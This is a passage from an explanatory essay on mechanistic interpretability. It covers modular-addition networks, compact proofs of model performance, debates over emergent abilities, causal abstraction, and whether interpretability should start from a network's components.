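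Both teams had established what went into the MLP layer and what came out, but not how the layer turned one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the neurons in pizza networks together estimate the area under a curve, much as students do by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the exact area is proportional to the score the algorithm needs. In the network they examined most closely, which worked with remainders after dividing by 59, the neurons' total differed from the exact area by only 3 to 5%.

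They also explained why the network's final scores fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, although the network was supposed to be using the pizza algorithm. The clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the scores, and the pizza formula explained 86%. Most neurons also respond weakly to a second circle, on which every number moves twice as far, and an account based only on each neuron's main activity had missed this response. It helps most when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other, where the pizza algorithm is weakest.

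*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) has since reported the same trigonometric rules in a network that generates images of the answers. But *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes later work that conflicts with some details of Nanda and colleagues' original interpretation. In that work, simple waves fitted the first-layer neurons best, and products of waves were needed only in later layers.

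### Turning an explanation into a proof

We can test an explanation by whether it helps us prove how well the network performs. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks for modular addition, built from perfect waves, almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. A trained network has a fixed number of neurons and imperfect waves, so a proof about it must allow for every departure from the ideal.

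Running a network on every possible input also proves how well it performs, and requires no understanding of how it works. But this soon becomes impractical, because each added token multiplies the number of possible inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has about 17 million possible inputs. The head attended about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one below it, then copied what it attended to.

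The more of this explanation a proof used, the shorter it was, but the less it guaranteed:

| Method of proof | Approximate calculations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee falls because the explanation is incomplete, and a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a hundred small unexplained terms each raise or lower a score by 1 at random. Together they typically change it by about 10, but someone who doesn't know how they combine must allow for a change of 100. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors grow quickly as they pass through more components, and consider this a key obstacle to short proofs about networks.

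Yip and colleagues had the same problem. The real error in their sum of rectangles was 3 to 5%, but without trying every input they could prove only that it was at most 48 to 70%, depending on the circle. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a tension between tightness and compactness, and suggests judging an explanation by whether it improves the available trade-offs between the two.

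This test can favour one explanation over another. Two groups had given conflicting accounts of networks that learn to combine permutations (ways of rearranging a set of items). Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, could not derive a useful guarantee from either account, and found structure that both had overlooked. For networks trained on the rearrangements of five items, their own account led to a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Such a proof does not show that an explanation is the only correct one. The other 55% of networks may work differently, or their accuracy may just be harder to bound.

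All these proofs also depend on an exact definition of a right answer. Addition has one, but nobody has written one for medical advice.

A less demanding aim is to estimate a network's average performance from its weights, without running it on any inputs. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on a random sample of inputs with the same amount of computing. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) proposes this as a practical step towards full understanding and calls such estimates "deductive", the word Mill used for his own method.

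Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of networks with random weights. Their method starts from the average and spread of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the averages of the activations, how they vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. It did especially well on rare outcomes, which a random sample is likely to miss. But training gives weights a structure that random weights lack, so these results do not show that the method would work on trained networks.

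### Abilities that appear suddenly

Grokking happens as one network trains for longer. Larger language models can also seem to suddenly gain an ability that smaller ones lack, and arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose a task has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who saw only the final score might conclude that the ability had appeared without any earlier progress on the steps.

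In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Wei and colleagues recognised that strict marking could hide gradual progress. They also showed, as Nanda and colleagues note, that the models' loss on ordinary text fell smoothly over the range where test scores jumped. But they doubted that marking fully explained the jumps, since scores also jumped on some multiple-choice tests.

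Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how researchers measured performance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only for choosing the correct option. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters it got wrong, the improvement was much smoother. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

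Like an interaction, a jump can depend on the choice of scale, but it can still be important. For example, an engineer who needs a correct sum cannot use one with a single wrong digit.

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump either. In the modular-addition network, the test loss fell suddenly, even though loss registers partial improvement. The fall was abrupt because one mechanism replaced another.

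Skills in a network can also combine by multiplication. In 2023 Maya Okawa and colleagues trained image generators on simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size. The ability to draw a combination missing from the training images appeared suddenly, because it depended on the product of several simpler skills that had each improved more gradually.

In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small networks of several sizes, with many copies of each that differed only in their random starting weights. At some sizes the copies fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not. The share that had learned it changed gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one network of each size could see performance jump at a size that depended on chance. Developers of the largest models can seldom afford to train more than one copy.

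Mistakes are also not independent. If they were, a model that gets 99% of steps right would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9% right would have the same chance of completing 693. Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models a long but simple task, along with all the information and instructions they needed. Many models became less accurate per step as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes in the text made further mistakes more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason at length before each answer largely avoided it.

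The jump follows from facts about the steps, so it is not emergence in Broad's sense. But predicting a jump is harder than deriving one afterwards. A forecaster would have to know which steps a task requires, how each improves as models grow, and how mistakes in one affect the others.

### Laws that begin partway up

The ten-step calculation starts from steps rather than neurons. Mill similarly hoped to explain living things from a few laws of life, which would first appear when a moderate number of elements combined in fairly simple ways. He expected the same approach to work for chemistry, the mind and even politics.

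The MB-pol model of water starts from groups of two or three molecules and works up to the behaviour of the whole. A similar approach might work for a language model if groups of its components followed simple laws that stayed the same in different settings.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a law for networks that do modular addition. The law resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be in the list 3, 10, 17 and so on, and also in the list 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number from 0 to 90 in both lists is 10.

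In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. The right answer is in the overlap between groups from different circles. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock and pizza networks and in networks with one to four layers. They also proved that the number of circles needed for the right answer to score well above the wrong ones grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Results from the trained networks were broadly consistent with this.

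If this is right, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more general procedure, and the law for groups of neurons is more stable than the details of any single neuron. The proofs assume that each neuron follows a simple wave, an assumption the researchers checked by experiment. It is still a conjecture that the same kind of law holds for other mathematical operations, and a language model's tasks rarely have such a neat structure.

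### What must match between a network and a simpler model

A law that begins partway up amounts to a claim that a simpler model describes the network. The theory of *causal abstraction* makes this claim precise. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed model is a program that adds the first two to get a subtotal and then adds the third. In the definitions set out by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the program describes the network if four conditions hold:

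- The program and the network give the same answers.
- Each variable in the program, such as the subtotal, has its own part of the network's activity and a rule for translating that activity into the variable's value. The parts must not overlap, though some activity can be left over.
- Every value that a variable can take corresponds to some state of the network.
- Changing a variable in the program has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

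The last condition is the most demanding. Suppose the network is adding 2, 3 and 4. If a researcher replaces its subtotal for 2 + 3 with the subtotal for 5 + 6 from a run on 5, 6 and 1, the network should answer 15. Researchers usually make many such swaps and report how often the network gives the answer the program predicts.

Variables rarely correspond to separate sets of neurons. So researchers first transform a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, assign variables to parts of that list, make the swap there, and transform the result back. They usually allow only linear transformations, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition does not require linearity, and Sutter and colleagues asked what would happen without it.

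"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some transformation will match the two perfectly. One assumption is that different inputs never produce identical activations. In experiments with complicated enough transformations, language models with random weights passed 100% of the swap tests for the task with Mary and John, although they had learned nothing. So did small trained models that could not do the task.

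This is possible because a complicated transformation can compute the algorithm itself. If every input produces different activations, the transformation can identify the input from them and then set the activations so that the later layers produce the algorithm's output. In that case, we learn more about the transformation than about the network from the match.

Restricting the search to linear transformations avoids this problem, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some information in other ways. Even in the modular-addition network, weighted sums of activations give the sine and cosine of a number's position, but no weighted sum gives the angle itself. A linear search would find the sine and cosine but could miss the angle, though all three describe the same position.

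Sutter and colleagues also found that, as training progressed, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect match, so the simplicity of a match is also evidence. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. One approach, based on compact proofs, is to count the transformation as part of the proof. If the transformation does most of the computation, the proof will be no shorter than one that runs the network on every input.

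More than one account can also match the same network, as the earlier experiment with "exclusive or" showed. Allowing only simple transformations rules out absurd accounts, but several reasonable ones may remain.

### What a list of components leaves out

The modular-addition network has 12,769 possible inputs, and its surroundings never change. A language model's behaviour, by contrast, depends on its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents it has been given, and the tools it can use. In Mill's terms, the collocation includes these circumstances as well as the weights, but a list of the network's components would leave the circumstances out.

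A small change in a network's input can have a large effect on its behaviour. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each problem in an arithmetic test, and one OpenAI model's score rose from 18% to 79%. The model's weights were the same in both tests, but the added sentence led it to write out intermediate results before answering.

Surroundings matter even more when a model acts repeatedly. Suppose a model edits a computer program, runs it and reads the error message before making the next edit. Each action changes what the model reads next, much as a planet's motion changes the gravitational pull on it. A researcher who understood every attention head would still need to know what was in the files to predict the model's behaviour. This does not make the behaviour impossible to derive, since Mill's derivations always required facts as well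 as laws. But explaining the network is not enough to explain what it will do in a particular office, because that also depends on the colleagues and passwords there.

### Should anyone start from the parts?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of effort to explain networks from their components had produced little of practical use. They doubted that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. In their view, large neural networks are complex systems like the weather or the brain, which scientists study mainly through higher-level patterns. They recommended working from the top down, by finding activity across the whole network that corresponds to something like honesty and learning to control that activity.

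Their stronger argument is the track record. Earlier in 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and had made research on them a lower priority.

The argument from size is weaker. The modular-addition network has roughly 227,000 weights, but its algorithm can be described in four steps. *AlgZoo*, a collection released by the Alignment Research Center in January 2026, contains networks with only 8 to 1,408 weights that are intended as hard tests of whether a network can be understood completely. One task Hilton describes is finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Whether a network has a short explanation therefore depends on what it has learned as well as on its size. This gives little reason to expect short explanations of language models, which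 have learned an enormous number of irregular facts.

The comparison with weather also supports both sides. Forecasters' physics-based models start from blocks of air, which are larger than molecules but smaller than whole storms.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that a sudden rise in a test score is not enough to call an ability emergent. In the sciences of complex systems, emergence means that a higher-level description with a few new variables can replace a detailed description of the parts, as pressure and temperature can replace the positions and speeds of the molecules in a gas. To claim emergence in a language model, one would have to identify such variables and show that they are enough to predict its behaviour.

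This standard is stricter than Wei and colleagues' and more useful, because it requires a law instead of a surprise. It also leaves work for people who study components. Sutter and colleagues show how easily one can find high-level variables that fit a network without describing how it works, and experiments on the parts are one way to tell which variables do describe it.

Many interpretability researchers have responded by lowering their aims. Neel Nanda led the work on modular addition and later led interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In late 2025 his team said it was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems. The team would use whatever method worked, trying simple ones first, and measure progress on tasks where it could check the answer. A partial account may be enough to find out why a model gave one strange reply or to detect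 a known kind of misuse.

ARC's *AlgZoo* takes the opposite view, arguing that researchers with ambitious aims have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormously complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. It holds that the field is not close to fully understanding even the networks in the AlgZoo collection. Understanding a network with a few hundred weights should probably become easy before anyone can understand a model with billions.

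The two programmes meet different needs. A detector that catches harmful requests in tests is useful whether or not anyone knows why it works. But it relies on an empirical law, so its developers will have to test it again when users start phrasing such requests in a new way.
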